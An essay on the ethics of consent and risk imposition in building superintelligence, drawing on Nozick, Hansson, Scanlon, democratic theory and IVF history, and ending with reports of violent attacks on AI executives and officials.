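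In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised the central difficulty. If people have a right not to be killed, how small must a risk of death be before imposing it on them no longer violates that right? Imposing a one in ten risk surely violates it, but every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. If pedestrians had a right against any increase, nobody could drive without permission from everyone in town.

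Philosophers call this the **paralysis problem**. Sven Ove Hansson gives another example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). You could veto my driving, and I could veto your coal fire because the smoke might make me ill. We would all block each other in what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Nozick also saw a problem with the obvious solution, which is to ignore risks below some limit. His tradition of rights holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. It sets no minimum for harms that are certain, so it has no principled way to set one for probabilities. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers the problem apparently fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the limit lies.

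One solution is to consider more than the probability of harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes two ways to judge how risky an action is. Roughly, a harm can be improbable, or it can be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. When a careful driver kills someone, there is usually a special explanation, such as brake failure. It is less clear that a superintelligence killing everyone would need one. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, nothing unusual would have to go wrong for that to happen.

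The paralysis problem shows only that some risks don't need the consent of everyone they affect. Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when something else overrides it. The usual justifications, most of which apply to driving, are that the risk is small, that the people exposed to it benefit, that they receive compensation, or that the risk is part of a fair system of rules.

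### Is the risk small enough?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

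Aaronson chose 2% for himself, whereas safety regulators have to choose limits for other people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same approach to other dangerous sites. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that operators must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". If a risk falls between intolerable and broadly acceptable, they must still show that it is as low as reasonably practicable.

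A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years comes to about 1% a year for each person. That is a hundred times the nuclear limit and ten thousand times the level that regulators find broadly acceptable. Superintelligence would meet the limit only if the 10% estimate were a hundred times too high. This comparison favors the builders because it counts only the risk to each individual. HSE separately considers accidents that could kill many people, and extinction would kill far more people than any reactor accident could.

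Proponents can answer that a cure for ageing would be worth a much greater risk than a nuclear power station, which only produces electricity that people could get in other ways. Perhaps it would, but then they are relying on the benefit being large and no longer on the risk being small.

Most AI developers have not said what level of risk they consider acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they instead usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Many also measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each company compares its model with those its rivals have already released, every company can find that its model adds very little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

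### Do the people at risk benefit?

Drivers and pedestrians exchange risks. I accept the danger from your car, and you accept the danger from mine. Hansson extends the idea to risks of different kinds. A factory near my home may pollute my air to make something you use, while a factory near yours makes something I use. We are both better off under a system that allows both.

The builders of superintelligence put other people at risk, while those people pose almost no comparable risk to them. A farmer in Nigeria, for example, does nothing that exposes Sam Altman to a similar danger. To justify the risk to the farmer, the builders have to show that he will benefit from superintelligence itself. He might, according to Bostrom's models, if the medical cures it develops reach him.

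But people have not agreed to something just because it would benefit them. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon's advice is sound and the operation would probably leave the patient better off. The right to refuse would be worth little if people could use it only to turn down things that were bad for them.

*The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Immanuel Kant in holding that we must never treat people merely as a means, and concludes that builders may not use people alive today to bring about a future utopia. This is a good objection to de Garis's Cosmists, who would sacrifice billions of people for artilects. It is less convincing against Bostrom, who wants superintelligence for the sake of the people it would endanger. The essay also calls even a 1% risk of death intolerable "in any other context".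 That is mistaken, since patients often accept worse odds, but those patients consent to the risk, which the public has not done with superintelligence.

### Could builders compensate everyone?

People often allow a dangerous activity on condition that whoever causes harm pays for it, which is why motorists carry insurance. Endörfer argues that compensation will probably be very important in reaching a compromise that lets highly beneficial activities go ahead.

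After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Madeleine Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest example of such harm. Nozick also pointed out that compensating victims does nothing for people who were afraid but came to no harm. Even if superintelligence turned out to be safe, many people would have spent years fearing for their children.

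Builders could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, as employers do when they offer higher wages for dangerous work. American regulators infer from such wages and similar choices that preventing one death is worth roughly $13 million. At that rate, compensation for a 10% risk of death would be $1.3 million per person. Paying every American would take about $450 trillion, some fifteen times what the country produces in a year. The actual price would be higher, because workers who accept a few hundred dollars for a tiny risk would demand far more than a proportional sum for a large one. Builders might offer a share in the future gains instead. But a person who thinks the offer is too low can't avoid the risk by refusing it.

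### Are the rules fair?

Hansson doesn't think total benefit alone justifies a risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance each. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman would cause fewer expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to impose such a high risk on one person.

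He tries several rules and rejects those that permit too much or too little. He settles on the rule that others may expose a person to risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person. The system must be equitable because otherwise a ruling class could leave all the dangerous jobs to the poor and defend this by saying the poor were still slightly better off than they would be outside society.

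Building superintelligence satisfies this rule in one respect, because extinction would kill the builders along with everyone else, so nobody would be in the repairman's position. But the benefits could be very unequal, and Bostrom himself notes that the people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Control over the decision is also unequal, because a handful of companies choose how much risk everyone runs, and the rest of the world has no agreed way to make them lower it.

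Builders could in principle correct this. Building superintelligence might be permissible without everyone's agreement, as driving is, if binding rules kept the risk low, spread the gains widely and gave outsiders real influence. Nobody has set up such a system, so the fourth premise holds for now.

### Is using AI a form of consent?

Some proponents say that people have already consented by using ChatGPT and similar products. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel disagreed in a 2024 essay on whether companies should get the public's permission before trying to build a godlike AI. She argued that consent has to be informed and free, but many users don't know how AI harms society, and some use it only because they would fall behind at work otherwise.

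That describes some users better than others, since nobody forces a parent to ask a chatbot for a shopping list. Samuel's stronger reply is that people can agree to use a particular product without agreeing to what its maker plans to build next. Someone who uses a translation app hasn't agreed to let its maker build a machine that could take over the world.

Users also can't consent for anyone else. Only about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to the Pew survey described earlier, and many people in the world have never used one. Even if every subscriber signed a form accepting the risk of extinction, their consent wouldn't cover anyone who hadn't subscribed.

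### What people would agree to

When an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery, doctors can't ask for her consent, so they rely on hypothetical consent, the assumption that she would agree. Builders of superintelligence can ask people, and many of those polled say no. Builders can't override that refusal by assuming that people would agree.

Philosophers also use hypothetical consent to work out which rules are fair. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar idea earlier, thought they would choose whatever gave the best result on average. Applied to superintelligence, Rawls's rule seems to favour extreme caution, while Harsanyi's might favour a launch if the average gain in life were large enough.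 Hansson concludes that nobody has shown how people who use different rules for risky decisions would reach agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that facing real dangers is quite unlike not knowing one's place in society.

T. M. Scanlon offers a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), under which an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it. He imagines Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon says the station must rescue him, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers, and the viewers' small losses can't be added together to outweigh his. By the same reasoning, builders can't justify risking someone's life because millions of people would find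 superintelligence convenient. But they can point to a cancer patient who will die without it, and her complaint is as serious as anyone's.

Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before anyone knows what will happen, when each person has only a chance of harm, or afterwards, when some have been unlucky. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends comparing them afterwards, though he accepts that this seems to forbid many worthwhile activities. Driving, for instance, is hard to justify to the people it kills. Superintelligence is unusual because it would kill nobody if it succeeded and everyone if it failed, so nobody would die for the benefit of survivors. Someone who refused the gamble could still complain that others had risked her life anyway.

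### Can governments consent for their citizens?

Governments expose people to risk when they license power stations, set speed limits or send conscripts to war. These decisions bind even citizens who object, at least in a democracy where they can vote and campaign against them. Even the limits on nuclear risk have a political basis. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its guidelines because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, had recommended it. He wrote in his report that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

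Häggström thinks superintelligence needs this kind of collective consent. He calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and said in 2025 that "we have none of this". In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all, and warn that the public may lose its chance to influence the answer. A government does not consent on anyone's behalf merely by failing to pass a law.

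In 2016, Altman seemed to agree that outsiders should have a say. He told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board. If he weren't involved, he said, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and objects that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked the public whether it wants their systems.

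American voters and Congress can't consent on behalf of people in other countries, such as Brazilians, who would also die in a catastrophe. Proponents might point out that nuclear-armed countries have endangered foreigners for decades without asking them. But many people consider that a serious wrong, and it is at best a weak precedent for endangering them again.

### A vote on 90% utopia and 10% extinction

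Suppose that experts know how to build superintelligence and will build it if a majority approves in a worldwide vote. It has a 90% chance of curing every disease, letting people live as long as they like and making everyone richer than today's richest person. It has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Now suppose that 60% vote yes and 40% vote no, counting all eight billion people as voters for simplicity. The 4.8 billion who voted yes have accepted the risk to themselves, but the other 3.2 billion have refused it, and going ahead would kill 320 million of them on average. If three passengers in Häggström's taxi wanted to jump the bridge and two didn't, most people would think the driver should stop.

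Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block superintelligent AI for the whole world. If each person had a 99.9999% chance of agreeing, about 8,000 people would still refuse. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that requiring unanimity amounts to a complete prohibition, which he calls "a bit much" even for him. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

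This weaker position is sensible, but it gives up much of the original argument. Informed consent in medicine protects a patient no matter how many people disagree with her. Hansson has argued elsewhere that a procedure which "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" shouldn't be called informed consent. If a majority may go ahead, its authority must come from something other than informed consent, such as the right of majorities to settle common questions, which the next section discusses.

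The minority still has a claim after losing the vote. Hansson says that other considerations can override a person's right against risk without cancelling it. The winners would still have to make every reasonable effort to reduce the risk to the 3.2 billion people who refused. If a few more years of research could cut it from 10% to 2%, launching at 10% would wrong them even after a fair vote. Children would have a similar claim, and about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen. A parent's decision to accept the risk for a healthy child is quite different from a decision to accept treatment for a sick one.

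The hypothetical vote is also much fairer than the real situation, because the voters know the odds, the benefits reach everybody, and the voters are asked for their consent. None of this is true of superintelligence, so a person could vote yes and still object to what AI companies are doing.

### One operation for two patients

Bostrom's analogy has a single patient, but suppose there are two and the surgeon must operate on both or neither. One has a few months left and wants the operation. The other expects to live another thirty years and would rather spend them with his family than take a 10% chance of dying tomorrow. Bostrom accepts that two such people would want different launch dates, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't explain why the first patient's reasons should count as permission to operate on the second.

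The second patient might be more cautious than the first even if both had the same number of years left. Research at Stockholm University defends the view that a person's right against risk is stronger the more averse they are to risk, because their caution is evidence of how much they value what the right protects. This view would favour the patient who refuses, but it could also give the most risk-averse person in the world something close to a veto.

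Courts have faced choices somewhat like this one. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania judge to make his cousin donate marrow. The judge called the cousin's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the procedure, and McFall died soon after. In 2000, English judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes. The operation was certain to kill the weaker twin, but without it both would probably have died within months.

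Building superintelligence resembles the cousin's case if you are a healthy 25-year-old, because you would be taking on a danger for somebody else's sake, and looks more like the twins' case if everyone involved is close to death. But neither twin was old enough to refuse, and most people in the world have decades left to live. The surgery analogy therefore supports going ahead when patients accept the operation, but it gives builders very little authority over people who don't accept the risk.

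### Forbidding it also lets people die

A ban on superintelligence would also impose a risk on people who haven't consented to it, including dying patients whom the technology might save. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. If building superintelligence and banning it would each lead to the deaths of people who wanted the other, consent seems unable to decide between them.

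The usual answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A company whose AI killed everyone would have caused those deaths, whereas a company that declined to build it would only have failed to save people from diseases it didn't cause. Most of us accept some such difference, or we would think spending money on a holiday instead of famine relief was as bad as murder.

A legal ban is harder to defend this way because it stops others from attempting a rescue. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't say he merely failed to help. But people may block a rescue that endangers others. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people but can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. She thought the driver had to stop. A police officer who made him stop would surely do nothing wrong.

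The person on the road in Foot's example would live if the driver stopped, while everyone put at risk by superintelligence will die eventually anyway. This makes the difference between causing death and allowing it smaller, but doesn't remove it. A failed launch would take away years that people would otherwise have had, whereas a ban would withhold extra years that they could get only through someone else's work and at the risk of other people's lives.

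How much difference this makes depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. As the previous section showed, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, delay stops being worthwhile after about two years, when the risk has fallen to 8%. If causing a death is ten times as bad, it is worth waiting about 24 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.8%. The factor of ten is invented, but even someone who chose a much larger one would eventually have to accept the launch, as long as research kept making it safer. So the reply is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a long delay.

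The extra weight also applies only to people who haven't accepted the risk. If nearly everyone wanted to take it, builders would have a much better case for going ahead soon. But they would first have to find out how many people do. In the surveys described earlier, most Americans didn't want companies to build superintelligence at all.

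## Whether a majority's objection should bind the builders

A vote can bind people who never agreed to its result. Someone who votes against a tax still has to pay it, because a country needs one tax law and majority voting gives each citizen an equal part in choosing it. If whether to build superintelligence is also a question that needs one answer for everyone, a majority could forbid companies to build it without the agreement of those who want it.

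At present, the majority against superintelligence appears only in surveys, which have no legal force. If a majority has the right to stop the builders but has not yet used it, the builders still have to decide whether to wait.

### The all-affected principle

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. This gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Foreigners have no lawful way to stop him, so one country sends soldiers. Fung and Gray (2024) use the story in *The All-Affected Principle* to introduce the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Building superintelligence is a similar case because it is also a private project that could change life everywhere.

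Roman law had a similar maxim, that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form in 1970, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. But he also saw how far it might extend the vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

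In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might *possibly* affect them. He included possible effects because the actual ones depend on how the vote goes. If a town votes against building an airport, no planes disturb the people in the next valley, so a rule that counted only actual effects would imply that those people never deserved a vote.

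Against Goodin, *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends counting only actual effects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democracies. These disputes matter less for superintelligence than for airports, because a machine that could kill or rule everyone affects everyone on either reading.

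Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) explains why votes usually include only people within the same borders. Neighbours used to deal with each other more often, more deeply and on more matters than with strangers, so it made sense for them to set rules together. He thinks distance has since become a poor guide to who affects whom. It is especially poor when a decision in San Francisco to build superintelligent AI could kill people in Nigeria.

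Miller (2020) replies in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that having something at stake usually entitles people to due consideration, not to a vote. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Miller prefers the **all-subjected principle**, which gives votes to the people a government can compel to obey, because its laws shape their whole lives.

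His example gives the builders little support. Applicants stay off the committee because they would favour themselves, but an AI company that decides whether to build superintelligence is both applicant and committee. Even if outsiders are entitled only to due consideration, someone impartial has to give it. Consultation run by the companies could easily become what Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call "participation-washing", in which people can comment but have no power. If a superintelligence ended up running the world, everyone would be subject to it or to its owners, so Miller's principle might give outsiders a vote too.

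### Which public counts

Voters can't settle who should vote by voting on it, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of Stockholm's referendum on charging drivers to enter the city. Many people complained that suburban commuters had no vote.

Arrhenius distinguishes the ideal of democracy from the methods for pursuing it. The ideal might be that everyone affected by a decision has influence over it. A world referendum is unlikely soon, so national votes may be the best method available, even though they leave out most of the people affected.

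A national vote has more authority to stop superintelligence than to approve it. American voters can forbid a company to build something in California without asking Brazil, just as they can close a factory there. As the previous section argued, they can't accept a risk of death on Brazilians' behalf. But a ban would also affect Brazilians, including those with diseases that an American superintelligence might have cured, so the all-affected principle entitles them to a say in the ban too. Nobody knows what they would choose, and people in many countries worry less about AI than Americans do, so opponents don't know that humanity as a whole objects.

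The principle also suggests that people with more at stake should have more influence. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses weighting votes this way. Under such a rule, cancer patients and parents of small children could both ask for extra votes, for opposite reasons. Giving everyone one vote avoids that dispute but treats very unequal stakes as equal.

Future people can't vote. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent them, but Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that leaving them out violates the principle, because he thinks we can't affect people who live several generations from now. A well-known argument supports something like this view. Our choices change which people are born, and a person who owes her existence to a choice can hardly complain that it made her worse off. Even if Tännsjö is wrong, a proxy would not know how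 to vote. De Garis would want one who spoke for the artilects, and most parents would want one who spoke for their great-grandchildren. Future generations therefore give present voters a reason to be careful but don't add votes to either side.

### Research that no law forbids

The builders' simplest defence is that they are breaking no law. In a free country people may do what the law does not forbid, and many countries specifically protect research. Germany's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of research.

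This protection exists for a good reason. The British physiologist Robert Edwards spent years developing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) while most of the establishment refused to discuss it seriously. *Robert Edwards*, a history of that work, reports that Parliament approved IVF only in 1989, 24 years after he set out the idea in the *Lancet* and 11 years after the first birth. If he had needed permission to start, many families would have waited much longer for children, and some would never have had them.

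Disapproval alone should not stop research. But even John Stuart Mill, who defended individual liberty against majorities in *On Liberty* (1859), allowed society to interfere with conduct that harms others. Couples who used IVF accepted most of the risk themselves, and people who thought it sinful could avoid it. People who object to superintelligence because it might kill them are trying to protect themselves, not impose their tastes on researchers, and freedom of research doesn't give scientists a right to experiment on people who have refused.

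The lack of a law is also weaker evidence of public consent when builders work to prevent one. In 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. They are entitled to do this, but people who campaign against a law can't then treat its absence as the public's permission.

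The surveys give the builders a moral reason to wait, though they place no legal duty on anyone until a legislature acts. A landowner may ignore neighbours who object to the colour of his barn, but if they object that he is storing explosives beside their houses, he ought to stop until somebody with authority has looked into it.

### The competence objection

Many proponents think the public knows too little about AI for its objection to count. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 makes this worry precise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right if *p* is above one half, with its chance of being right approaching certainty,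 and less likely to be right if *p* is below one half.

With 1,001 voters, a majority needs at least 501 votes. The probability that it is right is

Σ C(1001, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 501 to 1,001

where C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 1,001. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is *wrong* about 99.9% of the time. An electorate slightly worse than a coin could therefore be almost certain to get superintelligence wrong.

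Ignorance alone would not make a majority reliably wrong, since a voter who knows nothing and guesses is right half the time. Suppose 900 of 1,001 voters guess and the other 101 are right 80% of the time. The guesses mostly cancel out, and the majority is right about 97% of the time. For a majority to be reliably wrong, something has to push voters towards the same mistake. Films about killer robots might push them towards opposing superintelligent AI, and advertising by AI companies might push them towards supporting it.

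But if something misleads many voters at once, their votes are not independent and the theorem no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because people who have never met may have read the same false report.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that news coverage of AI is broadly accurate, in which case each voter is right 60% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is misleading, in which case each voter is right only 35% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 55% of the time. But the majority in a group of 1,001 voters is right only about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always right when the coverage is accurate and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Adding a hundred million voters would not help. For the same reason, a proponent who thinks the average voter is right 45%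 of the time can't conclude that the majority is almost certainly wrong.

Builders also share sources, so a thousand researchers who read the same papers and work for the same few companies may have far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Teslo reports that Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who said people should be angry at him, also said that he and his colleagues "live in a bubble" and that he doesn't expect to meet the angry people.

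### Questions with no right answer

Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. Whether a particular system would escape human control is such a question, but whether people should want a world without work may not be, and if it is, engineers have no special way of finding the answer. Voters may misjudge what such a world would be like, and better information could change their minds, but they can't be wrong about whether to want it in the way they could be wrong about a chemical test.

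AI experts also disagree among themselves. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found 209 conclusions about extinction risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pessimists and optimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Differences in values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI's effect on human relationships.

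Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the pattern is plausible, and it partly supports each side. The danger of extinction is largely a technical question, and a majority of the public has no special insight into it. But deferring to the experts wouldn't give the builders permission either, because the experts are split.

The builders are also poorly placed to settle the disagreement, because many of them hold shares that would lose value if they stopped building. That doesn't make them wrong or dishonest, but a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if she is sure she could be fair.

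### Opposition that later faded

Proponents can point out that people have opposed technologies they later welcomed. IVF is the usual example. In 1969, most Americans told Harris pollsters that test-tube babies were against God's will. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* reports that a survey of 2,684 adults in August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, found 60% in favour and 28% opposed. In 2024, 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for helping infertile married couples with IVF rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

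These figures are weaker evidence of a great reversal in public opinion than they seem. Most people already supported IVF in every one of these surveys taken after it had worked. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes designer babies, accuses commentators of rewriting history when they say the public had to change its mind. The Harris poll found a majority uneasy about IVF before it existed, but people can think something is against God's will without wanting to outlaw it. Much of the serious resistance came from institutions and organised groups. Congress suspended federal funding for such research in 1974 under pressure from opponents of abortion, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*.

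Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy, which did much to reassure people. *A Baby Named Louise* describes how doctors performed more than 60 tests on her in her first days to show sceptics that she was normal. She later wrote that it was hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. Doctors could have abandoned IVF after a few bad results without harm to the rest of the world, but if the first superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

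Vaccination met much larger protests. An 1853 law made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales, and in 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against compulsion in Leicester. There were no opinion polls to show whether they spoke for a majority. Vaccination later wiped out smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. This is strong evidence that a popular movement can be badly wrong about a technology. But in 1898 Parliament let parents refuse vaccination on grounds of conscience, and builders can't offer anyone a similar exemption from superintelligence.

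IVF and vaccination are famous examples of technologies that overcame public opposition, partly because they turned out well. Most Americans still object to human cloning, decades after Dolly the sheep, and the public accepted asbestos and leaded petrol for much too long. Opposition to superintelligence may also fade, but that would not show the opposition was mistaken.

### The reversal test

Perhaps people object to superintelligence only because they prefer what they are used to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call an irrational preference for the current state of affairs **status quo bias**. They cite a study in which researchers offered Californian electricity customers the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable power, 60% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Among customers whose power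 was much less reliable, 58% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. If people think that either increasing or decreasing something would be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, the bias is a likely explanation. Bostrom and Ord had human intelligence in mind. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence by some safe method, but hardly any of them want to lower it.

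An opponent of more capable AI can take the same test by asking whether she would like to go back to the AI of 2020. If she would, she passes, because she has no special attachment to the present. If she would rather keep today's AI, she has to explain why AI should stop improving at about its current level.

An objector can answer the reversal test by saying that going further is too dangerous. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. She doesn't have to believe that AI is already at the best possible level. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Superintelligence would be a very large change, so the test is a weaker argument against someone who objects to it than against someone who objects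 to a slightly improved translation app.

AI is advancing quickly now, so people who want to slow it down are asking to change the status quo. A builder who thinks that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse has to explain why the current pace is right.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to account for the drawbacks of change itself. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and people take a gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. Almost nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

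Suppose a fault in computer chips makes AI worse, engineers compensate for it, and the fault then clears up, leaving AI better than it was before. Few people would want to cripple the improved AI if it were a slightly better chatbot, but crippling it would be sensible if it were a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. So this test doesn't expose a bias in opponents of superintelligence either.

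Bostrom and Ord's best point is about benefits that nobody can imagine yet. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, which is a good reason to think superintelligence might bring things of great value that no survey covers. But in their story the tribe itself would become more intelligent. Deciding whether to build superintelligent AI is more like the tribe deciding whether to let modern humans move into its valley.

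### What each side has to concede

Proponents who dismiss public opposition as ignorant can't cite public support as permission to build. If opinion turned in their favour next year, voters would still know little more about AI than they do now. Proponents should also accept that a democratic legislature is entitled to ban superintelligence within its own territory, even if the ban is a mistake. They could campaign to repeal it, as opponents of any other law do.

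Opponents have to concede that a majority can be wrong about the danger, and that an American majority does not speak for the world. They also have to say whether they would accept a majority vote to build. If 55% of the world voted yes while most researchers still thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a supporter of the Statement on Superintelligence could consistently oppose building it, because the Statement also requires scientists to agree that it is safe. She would then be treating public approval as necessary but not sufficient. Someone who would oppose superintelligence after any vote objects because of the danger, and should not present the current majority as the reason.

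It is fair to require more public support for building superintelligence than for refusing to build it. A country that votes against it can vote again in five years, while a decision to build may be final, and many constitutions require more than a bare majority for changes that are much easier to undo. But a vote against building is also final for people who die in those five years of something a superintelligence could have cured. Opponents who appeal to democratic authority therefore have to let the public reconsider. If scientists come to agree that superintelligence is safe and a large majority then wants it, these opponents have to let the builders go ahead.

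## Violent backlash: the prediction, the evidence and what follows from it

Most people who object to superintelligence will never attack anyone over it. De Garis predicted that some would, beginning with arson at robot factories and the assassination of company heads. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and there were other attacks and threats before and after it. Proponents can cite these incidents as evidence that the opposition is dangerous, while opponents can argue that they show the danger of ignoring the public. A handful of incidents doesn't prove either claim, but they are relevant to how companies, governments and campaigners should behave.

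### What counts as violence

Opposition to AI takes several forms, and some do far more harm than others:

- Protest is lawful. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reports that Malaysia had its first protest at a data-centre construction site in February.
- Civil disobedience breaks the law openly and peacefully, as members of Stop AI have done by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
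- Sabotage damages property. A German far-left group called Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory because it opposed Elon Musk, according to Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*.
- Attacks on people include shootings, firebombings and threats of them.
- States can attack too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March.

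Violent backlash here means sabotage or attacks on people by someone who objects to AI. The Iranian strikes don't qualify, because Iran was retaliating in a war with the United States and Israel. The Tesla case is doubtful, because the group objected to the factory's owner. Counting these cases and trespassing protesters as violent backlash would make it look much more common than it is.

### The attacks and threats

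Just after midnight on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. Gibson had supported a data centre in his district. He and his son escaped unhurt, and the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers".

Prosecutors allege that four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Investigators say he feared AI would destroy humanity and was carrying a list of AI executives and their addresses.

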